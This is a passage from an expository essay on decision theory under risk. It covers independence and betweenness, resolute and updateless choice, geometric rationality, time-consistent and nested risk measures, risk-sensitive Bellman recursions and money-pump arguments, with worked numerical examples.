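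Gul and Lantto prove that this condition is equivalent to *betweenness* for agents whose choices fit a single continuous ranking of lotteries and who always prefer better odds of higher payoffs. An agent satisfies betweenness if, whenever it is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Betweenness is weaker than independence. Indifference curves in Machina's triangle must be straight but need not be parallel, which allows many of the choices that expected utility cannot explain.

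They also prove that betweenness is equivalent to a condition on planning. Suppose someone finds two plans for Monday's commute equally good and better than all others. One is to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, and the other is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Under this condition, a plan to drive if it rains and walk if it is sunny should be just as good. Someone who accepts this can work out the best response to each kind of weather separately.

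The entropy objective fails this test. In the example with two inputs, answering A then B and answering B then A are both optimal plans, but an agent that takes its first answer from one plan and its second from the other scores 0. Gul and Lantto's condition therefore excludes some of the objectives for which choosing a whole policy matters most. Gul and Lantto suggest that the arguments for violating the condition, such as Machina's case of a mother with one treat and two children, are really about fairness in allocating indivisible goods. But the objective of a robot that should visit every part of a building also violates the condition, for reasons unrelated to fairness.

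### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen reached a position close to Machina's by examining the assumptions behind the usual argument for expected utility. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (McClennen, 1990) shows that independence follows from several plausible-looking conditions on choices made in stages. An agent that violates independence must therefore give up at least one of these conditions, and the three kinds of chooser give up different ones.

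Lotito illustrates this with an agent that prefers a certain $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The agent first picks one of two routes. The short route ends at once and pays $2,401 with a 34 per cent chance and $1 otherwise. The long route has a 66 per cent chance of ending with nothing, and otherwise leads to a choice between $2,400 for certain and the 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. The extra dollar on the short route is too small to change the agent's ranking, so its favourite plan is to take the long route and then gamble. Its second choice is the short route, and its last is the long route followed by the certain $2,400.

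| Chooser | Route | Choice at the end of the long route | Resulting prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Long | $2,400 for certain | 34 per cent chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing |
| Sophisticated | Short | Does not get there | 34 per cent chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Long | The gamble | 33 per cent chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing |

The naive chooser gives up dynamic consistency and ends up with the prospect it ranked last. The sophisticated chooser gives up the principle that a plan is equally acceptable whether the agent carries it out step by step or has a machine do it. It would pick the long route and the gamble if it had such a machine, but it settles for the short route because it knows that without one it would take the $2,400. The resolute chooser gives up forward-looking choice. At the end of the long route, it takes a gamble that it would refuse if someone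 offered it the same two options with no earlier stage.

Only the resolute chooser gets the prospect that all three ranked highest at the start, and it needs no machine to do so. Critics ask why it should still follow that ranking at the last choice, when it would now prefer something else.

Lotito treats Machina's agent and McClennen's as the same kind because they make the same choices, but they do so for different reasons. Machina's agent includes the 66 per cent risk it has survived when it compares its options, so it prefers the gamble. McClennen's agent takes the gamble because it resolved to, although it would choose the $2,400 if it considered only what lay ahead. So only McClennen's account needs an agent that can act against a present preference.

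That ability matters most when preferences change for reasons unrelated to chance. In an example from Hammond that Lotito discusses, a person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, and would rather never start than become an addict. But once they are taking the drug, they will want to continue. A naive chooser becomes an addict, a sophisticated one never starts, and a resolute one starts and then stops. The resolute plan is the best of the three for someone who can carry it out, but someone who wrongly believes they can will become an addict, which is the outcome they initially wanted least.

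### Risk-weighted expected utility

Machina and McClennen describe how an agent could stick to a plan, but they leave open how it should rank plans. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is one way to rank them. Economists had already used similar formulas to describe how people behave. Buchak defends hers as an account of how people should choose, as Elliott Thornley points out in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*.

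With the possible payoffs listed from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, the formula is

REU(X) = u(x₁) + Σᵢ r(P(X ≥ xᵢ)) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], for i from 2 to n

where r is the function that weights each step up in payoff. If r(p) is less than p, the agent discounts uncertain improvements more heavily than an expected-utility maximizer would.

The Allais lottery L1 gives a 99 per cent chance of at least $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500. With dollars as utility and r(p) = p^1.2, as before,

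REU(L1) = 0 + r(0.99) · 2,400 + r(0.33) · 100 ≈ 2,371 + 26 ≈ 2,398

which puts it just below L2, the certain $2,400.

Now suppose the draw happens in two stages. The agent first learns whether its ticket is one of the first 34. If not, it receives $2,400. If so, it chooses between $2,400 for certain and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. Planning to take the certain $2,400 is equivalent to L2, and planning to gamble is equivalent to L1, so beforehand the agent plans to take the $2,400. But if it learns that its ticket is one of the 34 and evaluates only the outcomes that are still possible, the gamble is worth 2,500 · r(33/34) ≈ 2,412, so it switches to the gamble.

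The switch happens because the news increases the gamble's advantage and disadvantage by different factors. Before the news, the chance of getting nothing lowers the gamble's value by about 29 points, and the chance of an extra $100 raises it by about 26. After the news, these figures are about 84 and 96. Under expected utility, both would grow by the same factor, 1/0.34, so the preference could not reverse.

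A resolute chooser keeps the $2,400, and so does an agent that follows Machina's recommendation to continue counting the 66 tickets. Buchak's formula ranks distributions, but it does not specify whether an agent should apply it to the whole plan or afresh after each piece of news.

### A couple choosing a city

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a different rule in 2022, which he calls *geometric rationality*. It suits an agent made up of several parties, or a person with several kinds of preference. Each party i has a utility function Uᵢ with values between 0 and 1 and a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The agent ranks lotteries by

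G(L) = Πᵢ ( E[Uᵢ | L] )^wᵢ

The objective is the weighted geometric mean of the parties' expected utilities. With only one party, it is that party's expected utility. Because the objective multiplies utilities instead of adding them, a plan that leaves one party with almost nothing scores badly however much it gives the others.

In Garrabrant's example, a married couple is deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Bob then learns he has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They will go if the offer comes, and they must decide where to live if it doesn't.

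Utilities of 1 for Atlanta and 0.4 for each of the other places fit Alice's preferences. For Bob, suppose the utilities are 0.1 for Atlanta, 0.4 for Boston and 1 for California. With equal weights, the geometric mean gives the same ranking as the product.

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
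| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.426 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.352 |

Boston ranks above Atlanta when those are the only two options, but adding an 80 per cent chance of California to both reverses the ranking, which violates the independence axiom. The chance of California already gives Bob so much that it seems fair for Alice to get her choice of Atlanta if the California offer falls through.

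Now suppose California falls through, and someone offers to let them move to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. If California had never been a possibility, they would have paid. But Garrabrant says they are happy to go to Atlanta because, although they know California is no longer possible, they still care about how well Bob would have done in the worlds where the offer came.

Garrabrant thinks the usual case for expected utility leaves out agents like this. In a comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, he argues that every argument for utility he knows of assumes or implies that, after an observation, an agent stops caring about the worlds where the observation went differently. Such an agent compares Atlanta with Boston without considering California, as the axiom requires. The criticism applies to Fallenstein's comparison of plans with evidence, which relies on how attractive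 a plan looks after each possible result. It applies less well to Armstrong's argument from many gambles, because his agent values the total of all its gambles at once, but he derives only an approximation to expected utility.

A critic can reply that an ordinary utility function fits the couple's preferences if it depends on whether a job offer fell through. Atlanta could then have a higher utility than Boston after a failed offer, and a lower one when there was never a job to hope for. This is the re-description strategy again, and it removes the puzzle for an 80 per cent chance.

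It runs into trouble when the chance of an offer varies. With the utilities above, the couple's fallback is Boston if that chance is below 1 in 9, and Atlanta if it is higher. At 5 per cent, for example, the plan with Boston scores 0.172 and the plan with Atlanta 0.141. The offer falls through in both cases, so the utility function would also have to depend on how likely the offer had been. Fallenstein's definition of an outcome rules out bare probabilities of that kind. The disagreement is then about whether an unrealized chance was still something Bob had. Machina's account of past risk suggests that it was, whereas someone who cares only about how people's lives actually go would say that Bob got nothing from it.

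The couple could also avoid this problem if Bob could compensate Alice at a fixed rate of exchange. They could then maximize the sum of their utilities and settle the difference between themselves. Garrabrant agrees, and says he chose such a large decision so that compensation would not be easy.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

*On The Independence Axiom* treats Garrabrant's point about observation and the rejection of independence as formally the same thing. They are closely related, but a theory of choice has to answer three different questions, and an agent can combine the answers in many ways:

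- How good is a given distribution of outcomes?
- Which distribution should the agent associate with each act or policy?
- How should choices made at different times fit together?

Expected utility, Buchak's formula and the geometric mean measure how good a distribution is. Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, is about which distribution goes with an act. An agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. *Causal decision theory* treats the contents as already fixed, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. *Evidential decision theory* treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, so taking only the closed box comes with a 99 per cent chance of $1 million.

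Changing the scoring rule makes little difference in Newcomb's problem. On the evidential view, taking one box is worth $990,000 in expectation and taking both is worth $11,000. Under Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², the figures are 980,100 and 1,100, so the agent takes one box under either rule. On the causal view, an agent with either rule takes both, because that is better whatever the closed box contains.

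The *counterfactual mugging* shows the reverse. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent Z dollars, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying gives an even chance of gaining Z dollars or losing $100. An agent that maximizes expected money adopts the policy if Z is more than 100. An agent with r(p) = p² scores the policy at −100 + ¼ · (Z + 100), so it adopts the policy only if Z is more than 300. If Z is 250, the two agents disagree, although both are choosing a complete policy before the toss.

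An agent can therefore choose its policy before observing anything and still maximize expected utility. Garrabrant's point weakens one argument for the independence axiom but does not by itself show that an agent should violate the axiom. An expected-utility maximizer also sometimes has to consider a whole policy. In the mugging, for example, what it receives after heads depends on what it would do after tails.

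The same case separates resolute agents from updateless ones. A resolute agent carries out a plan it has already adopted. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before observing anything, even if it made no plan then. Suppose the agent first hears of the game when the predictor tells it that the coin has landed tails. A resolute agent has no earlier plan to carry out, so if it considers only what is still possible, it keeps its $100. An updateless agent works out which policy would have been best before the toss and pays the $100 if Z is large enough.

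Garrabrant tells a version of the couple's story that illustrates this difference. Bob gets the offer and they decide on California without discussing a fallback, and then the money for the job disappears overnight. They made no agreement about Atlanta, but they may still go there because they would have agreed to it. Conversely, an agent that makes a plan after learning how the coin landed, and then sticks to it, is resolute without being updateless. Updateless decision theory adopts the updateless standpoint and has the agent choose a complete map from inputs to outputs.

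### Randomizing, and what it does to games

An expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible results, because the lottery's value is the average of theirs. Garrabrant's couple sometimes does. If California was never an option, going to Boston gives a product of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities of 0.16. If they instead roll a die and go to Atlanta on a 1 or a 2 and to Boston otherwise, Alice's expected utility is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.3, so the product rises to 0.18.

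This preference can make agreement possible. For example, two AIs might be considering a merger. The first wants at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and the second wants the same share turned into staples. A merged agent that maximized the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed. If the AIs knew the odds in advance, the one with the less likely goal would refuse to merge. An agent that maximized the product of their expected utilities would toss a fair coin to choose the goal, which both AIs might accept. They could also toss the coin first and then build an ordinary expected-utility maximizer for the winner.

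Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, describe a person who is indifferent between X and Y but prefers to toss a coin to choose between them. Once the coin has landed, the person would prefer to toss it again. If X is slightly better than Y, the person will never willingly accept Y. An agent that follows Machina avoids this problem because it still takes into account the outcome it would have received if the coin had landed the other way.

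Randomizing is central to game theory. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, and some games have an equilibrium only if players randomize. The standard proof that an equilibrium exists requires that any mixture of a player's best replies is also a best reply. Expected utility guarantees this, and so does a liking for mixtures. A dislike of mixtures can leave a game with no equilibrium at all, as in this example from Dekel and colleagues, where the row player's payoff comes first:

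| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Down | 0, 5 | 4, 0 |

The row player wants Up against Left and Down against Right, and the column player wants Right against Up and Left against Down, so no pair of definite choices is stable. If both maximize expected payoff, they reach an equilibrium in which the row player picks Up with probability 5/9 and the column player picks Left with probability 4/5.

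Now suppose the row player uses Buchak's formula with r(p) = p². If the column player picks Left with probability 2/3, Up and Down both score 4/9, or about 0.44. An even mixture of Up and Down yields at least 1 with probability 1/2 and 4 with probability 1/6, so it scores 1/4 + 3/36, or about 0.33. Whatever the column player does, this row player does better with a definite choice than with a mixture. The column player will then respond with a definite choice of its own, which makes the row player want to switch, and the cycle never ends.

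Dekel and colleagues cite Vincent Crawford's partial remedy. An *equilibrium in beliefs* still exists, in which the probabilities describe what each player expects the other to do, and neither player has to randomize.

Players who like mixtures have an equilibrium, but each of them must be willing to follow the result of their own coin flip. Under Machina's approach they always are, but they can no longer solve a game by working backwards from its last move and treating each remaining part as a separate game. Dekel and colleagues construct a simple two-move game in which three different equilibria pass a standard test for stability against small mistakes.

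If players instead apply the same preferences before and after the toss, as Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proposed, they may refuse to act on its result. Dekel and colleagues find that if players are restricted to strategies they would actually carry out, an equilibrium is guaranteed only under betweenness, which means that players neither like nor dislike mixing.

In a third approach, from Uzi Segal, players replace each later lottery with its *certainty equivalent*, the sure payment they value equally, before combining it with earlier chances. If each player thinks of their own randomizing as coming before the other's, an equilibrium always exists and the players are willing to carry it out, but if they think of it as coming afterwards, an equilibrium may not exist. In that case, mixtures of best replies are sure to be best replies in every game only if the player maximizes expected utility.

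## The case for objectives that can be re-applied at every step

Machina's agent and McClennen's both let a risk that never came true influence a later choice. In a third approach, the agent considers only what can still happen, and the restriction falls on its objective instead. It applies the same objective at every step, and that objective must be one that never leads it to overturn an earlier plan when re-applied this way.

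### A reversal under CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) cannot be re-applied at every step. Suppose an agent faces a fair coin flip. Tails pays 0, and heads gives the agent a choice between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 3 or 10 with equal chance. The agent maximizes CVaR at the 75 per cent level, the average payoff over the worst 75 per cent of cases.

| Choice after heads | CVaR before the toss | CVaR after heads |
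|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 3 or 10 | 1 | 5.33 |

Before the toss, tails fills 50 of the 75 percentage points, which leaves 25 for heads. With the sure 4, the average is 25 · 4 / 75 = 1.33. With the gamble, the 3 fills all 25 points and the 10 doesn't count, so the average is 25 · 3 / 75 = 1. After heads, the gamble's 3 fills 50 points and its 10 fills the other 25, so its average is (50 · 3 + 25 · 10) / 75 = 5.33, which is more than the sure 4. Before the toss, the agent therefore plans to take the sure 4, but after heads it takes the gamble.

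*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) presents a decision tree with the same kind of reversal. A companion paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), attributes the problem to the fact that the outcomes in the tail change from one stage to the next. In the coin example, the 10 enters the tail only after the coin lands heads.

The agent could keep to its plan by using a different level after heads. Only half of the heads cases fell in the original tail, so the right level is 50 per cent, at which the gamble is worth 3, less than the sure 4. But if tails had paid 100 instead of 0, all the heads cases would have been in the tail. The right level would then be 100 per cent, and the gamble would be worth its mean of 6.5, more than the sure 4. So an agent that looks only at what can follow heads cannot tell which level to use.

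Acciaio and Penner (2009) report a general version of this result in *Dynamic risk measures*. CVaR, which they call Average Value at Risk, is a convex risk measure, meaning that diversifying never increases the measured risk. Under a mild continuity condition, if an agent starts with CVaR, no choice of later convex measures makes the whole family consistent.

They add that CVaR fails even a weaker test, that an agent should accept today anything it is sure to accept tomorrow. Suppose the agent can buy the gamble for 5 after heads, for a net result of −2 or 5. After heads, buying has a CVaR of 0.33, so the agent buys. After tails, it has no objection to the plan because there is nothing to buy. But before the toss, the plan to buy after heads has a CVaR of −0.67, so the agent rejects it.

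### Why the entropic risk measure does not reverse

*A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Pitera, 2016) describes *time consistency*, the property that CVaR lacks. A measure is time-consistent if today's value of a prospect equals today's value of whatever the prospect will be worth tomorrow. The ordinary mean has this property because the average of the conditional averages is the overall average (the law of iterated expectations).

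The entropic risk measure inherits the property from the mean. Write C₀ for its value now and C₁ for its value once the agent has the first piece of news:

C₁(X) = −(1/θ) · log E[exp(−θX) | news]

Here θ measures how cautious the agent is. Rearranging gives exp(−θ · C₁(X)) = E[exp(−θX) | news]. If the agent now values C₁(X) as though it were the payoff, the logarithm and the exponential cancel:

C₀(C₁(X)) = −(1/θ) · log E[exp(−θ · C₁(X))]
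= −(1/θ) · log E[ E[exp(−θX) | news] ]
= −(1/θ) · log E[exp(−θX)]
= C₀(X)

The agent can therefore use a single number to represent everything that follows heads. A higher number after heads always means a higher value before the toss, so the ranking cannot reverse.

| Choice after heads | θ = 0.5, before | θ = 0.5, after heads | θ = 1, before | θ = 1, after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | 1.13 | 4 | 0.675 | 4 |
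| 3 or 10 | 1.17 | 4.33 | 0.669 | 3.69 |

An agent with θ = 0.5 prefers the gamble both before and after the toss, and one with θ = 1 prefers the sure 4 at both times. The preference changes at the same θ, about 0.685, in both cases.

The cancellation requires the same θ at both stages. An agent with θ = 1 before the toss and θ = 0.5 afterwards would plan to take the sure 4 but then gamble, just as the CVaR agent does. Acciaio and Penner prove that when the levels of caution are fixed in advance, the entropic measure is time-consistent only if they are all equal.

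### Why no other measure works

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that the entropic measure is the only one of its kind. Their theorem covers measures that meet these conditions:

- A prospect that pays at least as much in every case is worth at least as much.
- Adding a sure amount to a prospect raises its value by exactly that amount.
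- A possible loss always counts, however unlikely it is.
- Today's value depends only on the distribution of final payoffs.
- The measure is time-consistent.

The result also assumes that new, continuous randomness enters at every step. Every measure that satisfies all the assumptions is entropic with a constant θ. This family includes the mean as θ approaches 0 and the worst case as θ goes to infinity. A negative θ describes an agent that likes risk.

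Kupper and Schachermayer then drop the condition about sure amounts and slightly strengthen the others. The measures that satisfy the new conditions are those of the form u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), where u is a continuous, increasing utility function. These are the certainty equivalents of expected utility. They note that the actuary Hans Gerber had reached a similar result about insurance premiums that an insurer can calculate in stages.

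If only the final distribution matters, this approach leads back to expected utility, because the entropic measure ranks lotteries in the same order as exponential utility does. The approach can't be used to pursue objectives such as CVaR and mean minus variance. Hammond's theorem supports the same conclusion. As Gul and Lantto restate it, an agent maximizes expected utility if its choices fit one continuous ranking of lotteries that favours better odds of higher payoffs, and if it makes the same final choice in every decision tree where that choice appears.

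Kupper and Schachermayer's proof uses an unlimited number of steps, approximating each payoff by a random walk with tiny moves. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) proves the result with only two steps, which makes it easier to see where the expected utility comes from.

The argument begins with a lottery Y that takes place at the second step and is independent of the first. Suppose the first step is equally likely to produce red or blue, and the agent would value Y more after red than after blue. Two contracts each deliver Y at a price equal to its value after blue, one only if the first step produces red and the other only if it produces blue. The red contract must have a positive value today, and the blue contract a value of zero. But the two have the same distribution of final payoffs, so their values today must be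 equal. The agent must therefore value Y the same after either colour.

It follows that the agent can replace the lottery on each branch with its certainty equivalent. If c is the value of a lottery, then

c(p·A + (1 − p)·B) = c(p·c(A) + (1 − p)·c(B))

for any lotteries A and B. Swapping A for another lottery with the same certainty equivalent then makes no difference, whatever B is. This is the independence axiom for lotteries that the agent likes equally, and it has come from time consistency and the exclusive concern with final payoffs.

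A theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov, Mitio Nagumo and Bruno de Finetti developed around 1930 shows that such a rule, unless it depends only on the worst case, has the form u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for some function u. Adding m to every payoff must also add m to the value. This restricts u to straight lines and exponentials, because they are the only functions for which a sideways shift has the same effect as stretching the function and moving it up or down.

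### What constant caution costs

Kupper and Schachermayer show that, under the entropic measure, the value of two independent gambles together is the sum of their separate values. A hundred independent copies of a gamble are therefore worth a hundred times as much as one, which is awkward for agents that face many gambles.

In Thoma's rescue case, an agent with θ = 1 values the even chance of saving three people at about 0.64 lives, so it saves the one for certain. Over a hundred independent rescues, it values the gambles at about 64 lives and still prefers the certain 100, even though gambling every time would almost certainly save more. An agent with θ below about 0.48 gambles even on a single rescue. No value of θ therefore reproduces the behaviour of the agent that used CVaR at the 5 per cent level, which chose the certain option for a single rescue but gambled when there were a hundred.

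The agent's choice also depends on the size of the stakes. An agent with θ = 0.5 takes the gamble between 3 and 10 over a sure 4. If all the payoffs double, it takes the sure 8, just as an agent with θ = 1 takes the sure 4 at the original stakes. Someone might want a measure whose value doubles when every payoff doubles, as CVaR does. Kupper and Schachermayer show that the only members of the entropic family with this property are the mean and the worst case.

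### What the Bellman recursion can optimize

Reinforcement learning has a parallel result. In a Markov decision process, an agent collects rewards as it moves from state to state, and the next state depends only on the current state and act. The standard way to find the best policy is the *Bellman recursion*, a form of dynamic programming. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, ask which objectives for the total reward this recursion can optimize exactly. They let it track the whole distribution of future rewards from each state, so a failure cannot be due to missing information about the future.

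They show that the objective must have two properties. The first is independence, which is needed because the recursion is applied to each state separately. Their counterexample for objectives without independence has the same structure as the coin example. The second is that adding the same amount to every payoff of two lotteries never reverses their ranking, which is needed because the recursion does not use the amount the agent has already collected. Square-root utility lacks the second property, which is why the agent with 100 in hand took a gamble it would otherwise have refused.

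Independence reduces a continuous objective to expected utility with some function f. To see what the second property adds, let φ(h) be the sure payment that is as good as an even chance of 0 or h. The two must remain equally good when the agent already has x:

½ · f(x) + ½ · f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h))

Differentiating twice with respect to h and then setting h = 0 gives

f″(x) = 4φ″(0) · f′(x)

so the ratio of f″ to f′ is the same at every x. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this equation. Among continuous objectives, then, the recursion can optimize only the mean and exponential utility, or something that ranks policies the same way. For a cautious agent, the value of state s at step h is

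Vₕ(s) = maxₐ { −(1/θ) · log E[exp(−θ · (R + Vₕ₊₁(s′)))] }

where R is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. Ronald Howard and James Matheson published a recursion of this kind in 1972.

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. A recursion can compute the variance of a given policy's total reward if it also tracks the mean, but it cannot find the policy with the best trade-off between the two. Computing CVaR requires an approximation even for a fixed policy. Marthe and colleagues store the reward distribution as N equally weighted points and prove that the error is at most proportional to H²/N, where H is the number of steps. In a test with up to 70 steps and 1,000 points, the error did grow in proportion to H².

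Some learning algorithms still choose actions by CVaR or a similar criterion at every step. Marthe and colleagues' result means that these algorithms cannot guarantee the best policy by their own criterion, but the researchers note that the algorithms learned faster and obtained a higher average reward in some experiments. Adding the running total to the state allows other utility functions but requires more computation.

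With discounting, even exponential utility can't be re-applied at every step. Suppose an agent with θ = 1 halves a reward's weight for each step of delay. If it has to choose between the sure 4 and the gamble now, it takes the 4. If the same choice will come one step later, all the payoffs count half as much today. This has the same effect as halving θ, so the agent plans to gamble. When the choice arrives, the agent applies θ = 1 again and takes the 4.

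To avoid this reversal, the agent must reduce θ along with the discount, using θγʰ at step h, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, its caution falls to about 35 per cent of the original level after ten steps. Marthe and colleagues credit this approach to a 1987 paper by Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel. Its drawback, they note, is that the best act depends on the step number as well as the state, whereas an agent that maximizes the discounted mean over a long horizon can normally use the same rule throughout.

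### When the timing of news counts

Kupper and Schachermayer's uniqueness theorem assumes that today's value depends only on the distribution of final payoffs. Suppose one contract pays 10 if a coin lands heads tomorrow, and another pays 10 if a coin lands heads the day after, with both payments due at the end. The final payoffs have the same distribution, so the assumption requires the two contracts to have the same value today.

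Beiglböck and colleagues consider this too strict when information arrives over time. Under their weaker condition, *adapted law invariance*, the value may also depend on when and how the agent learns the result. Given a continuity condition and the requirement that possible losses count, they prove that the time-consistent measures are exactly those of the form

Rₜ(X) = ρₜ(distribution of Rₜ₊₁(X), given what is known at time t)

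Each ρₜ can be any one-period risk measure that depends only on a distribution and meets the same two requirements, and can differ between steps. *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time* (Cheridito and Kupper, 2010) had already shown that every time-consistent measure of this general type is a chain of one-step measures. Beiglböck and colleagues identify which one-step measures are possible.

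For example, an agent might use the mean for tomorrow's news and CVaR at the 75 per cent level for the following day's news. It would then value the first contract at 5 and the second at 3.33. The agent can therefore use CVaR after all, provided that it does so one step at a time.

### Nested risk measures

A *nested* CVaR works backwards from the last step, at each step taking the CVaR of the next step's CVaR. In the coin example, after heads, the sure 4 is worth 4 and the gamble is worth 5.33. Before the toss, the agent has an even chance of getting 0 or whichever of these values it chooses, and CVaR at the 75 per cent level is a third of the chosen value.

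| Choice after heads | Ordinary CVaR, before | Nested CVaR, before | Either, after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 3 or 10 | 1 | 1.78 | 5.33 |

The nested agent plans to gamble and does so. But its average payoff over the worst 75 per cent of final outcomes is still 1, not 1.78, so anyone who wanted to maximize that average should have taken the sure 4.

The two measures differ in how they shift weight towards bad outcomes. At the 75 per cent level, ordinary CVaR can raise the weight of any final outcome to at most 4/3 of its probability. Tails gets a weight of 2/3 and the 3 gets the remaining 1/3, which leaves none for the 10. Nested CVaR applies the same limit separately at each step. Heads gets a weight of 1/3, and at most two thirds of that can go to the 3, so the 10 has a weight of 1/9. Acciaio and Penner give the general formula.

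The nested measure is the less cautious of the two in this case, but it can also be far more cautious. Suppose an agent loses 100 only if two independent accidents happen on successive days, each with a 10 per cent chance. The overall chance of loss is 1 per cent, so ordinary CVaR at the 10 per cent level is −10. Under the nested version, the position is worth −100 after the first accident, because the second accident accounts for all of the worst 10 per cent of cases. The first accident likewise accounts for all of the worst 10 per cent of cases at the start, so the position is worth −100 then too. If the loss required five such accidents in a row, the nested agent would treat a loss with a one in 100,000 chance as certain.

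*Two steps to risk sensitivity* warns that nesting can sometimes be much more conservative. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025), which applies nested CVaR and entropic measures to training language models on human preferences, also describes nested measures as more conservative. The coin example shows that they are not always more conservative.

Nested CVaR has a natural use in setting reserves. Acciaio and Penner prove that it gives the smallest reserve that covers the final loss and that its holder can sustain at every step, when each change in the reserve is judged by ordinary CVaR. A bank that must satisfy its regulator every day may want this figure. Someone who cares only about the distribution of final losses needs a different one.

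The nested value also depends on how gradually the agent learns the outcome. A contract that pays 10 with a probability of one half is worth 3.33 at the 75 per cent level if the agent learns the result all at once. Suppose the agent instead first gets a hint that moves the chance of winning to three quarters or one quarter. The contract is worth 6.67 after the good hint and nothing after the bad one, so its value today is 2.22, although the final distribution has not changed.

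Time consistency alone does little to determine which policy to choose. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs one-step risk measures that make any policy time-consistent, provided no other policy uniformly beats it. In the coin example, the agent can justify planning to take the sure 4 and then taking it by using CVaR before the toss and the worst case after heads, under which the gamble is worth only 3. The choice of measure at each step needs a justification other than time consistency.

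### Carrying one number forward

Preferences that satisfy only betweenness offer a compromise. Gul and Lantto show that, within a given decision tree, an agent with these preferences behaves like an expected-utility maximizer whose utility function depends on the tree through a single number, the value of the best complete plan. Once the agent knows this number, it can choose the best act in each situation separately.

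For example, suppose an agent dislikes ending up below the value of its own plan. It values a plan at the number v that equals the mean payoff minus six times the average shortfall below v, where payoffs above v count as a shortfall of zero. In the coin example, the plan to gamble has a mean of 3.25, and its average shortfall is v/2 because tails pays 0. Solving v = 3.25 − 3v gives v ≈ 0.81. The plan to take the sure 4 is worth only 0.5, so the agent plans to gamble.

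If the agent evaluates the gamble from scratch after heads, the gamble is worth about 3.88, because the 3 now counts as a shortfall. The agent then switches to the sure 4, the opposite of the CVaR reversal. But if it keeps 0.81 as its reference point, both 3 and 10 are above that point, so it compares their mean of 6.5 with 4 and gambles as planned. To do this, it has to remember one number from before the toss, but not what each unrealized branch would have paid.

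Finding that number can take several rounds of calculation. To choose among n lotteries, Gul and Lantto test the midpoint of the range of possible values, keep the half that contains the best value, and repeat. Each round takes at most n expected-utility calculations. If payoffs run from 0 to 1,000, only lotteries whose values are within 1 unit of the best remain after ten rounds. However, a decision tree can contain a great many complete plans. Gul and Lantto also considered the experimental evidence inconclusive about whether people's choices satisfy betweenness.

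## Whether such preferences can be exploited

Few objectives can be re-applied at every step without reversing an earlier plan, and these few have drawbacks, such as the fixed caution of the entropic measure. The best-known argument for accepting these drawbacks is that an agent whose preferences lead it to reverse its plans will pay for things it could have had for free.

The simplest case involves circular preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a professor who prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. The professor starts with A and pays a dean $20 for each swap, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

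This proves little if the professor didn't know what was coming, since anyone can lose to someone who knows more. Gustafsson therefore counts a series of offers as a money pump only if the agent knows the whole series in advance, keeps the same preferences throughout, and still pays for something it could have kept for free. The payment can be anything the agent cares about, but it must leave the agent worse off however any chance events turn out.

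### A pump for the Allais choices

This pump uses the odds and prizes of Raiffa's urn, with 100 tickets in place of the balls. The *safe* plan pays $1 million on each of tickets 90 to 100. The *risky* plan pays $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 and nothing on ticket 100. Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under both plans. Many people prefer the safe plan if those 89 tickets pay $1 million each, and the risky plan if they pay nothing.

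Suppose they pay nothing, and the draw happens in two stages. The agent first learns whether its ticket is one of the last eleven, which has an 11 per cent chance. If it is, the safe plan now means a certain $1 million and the risky plan means a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Suppose that at this point the agent would prefer the certain million. An exploiter can then make two offers:

1. The agent starts with the safe plan. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to replace it with the risky plan for $1,000. The agent prefers the risky plan, so it pays.
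2. If the ticket turns out to be one of the last eleven, the exploiter offers to change the plan back for another $1,000. The agent now prefers the certain million, so it pays again.

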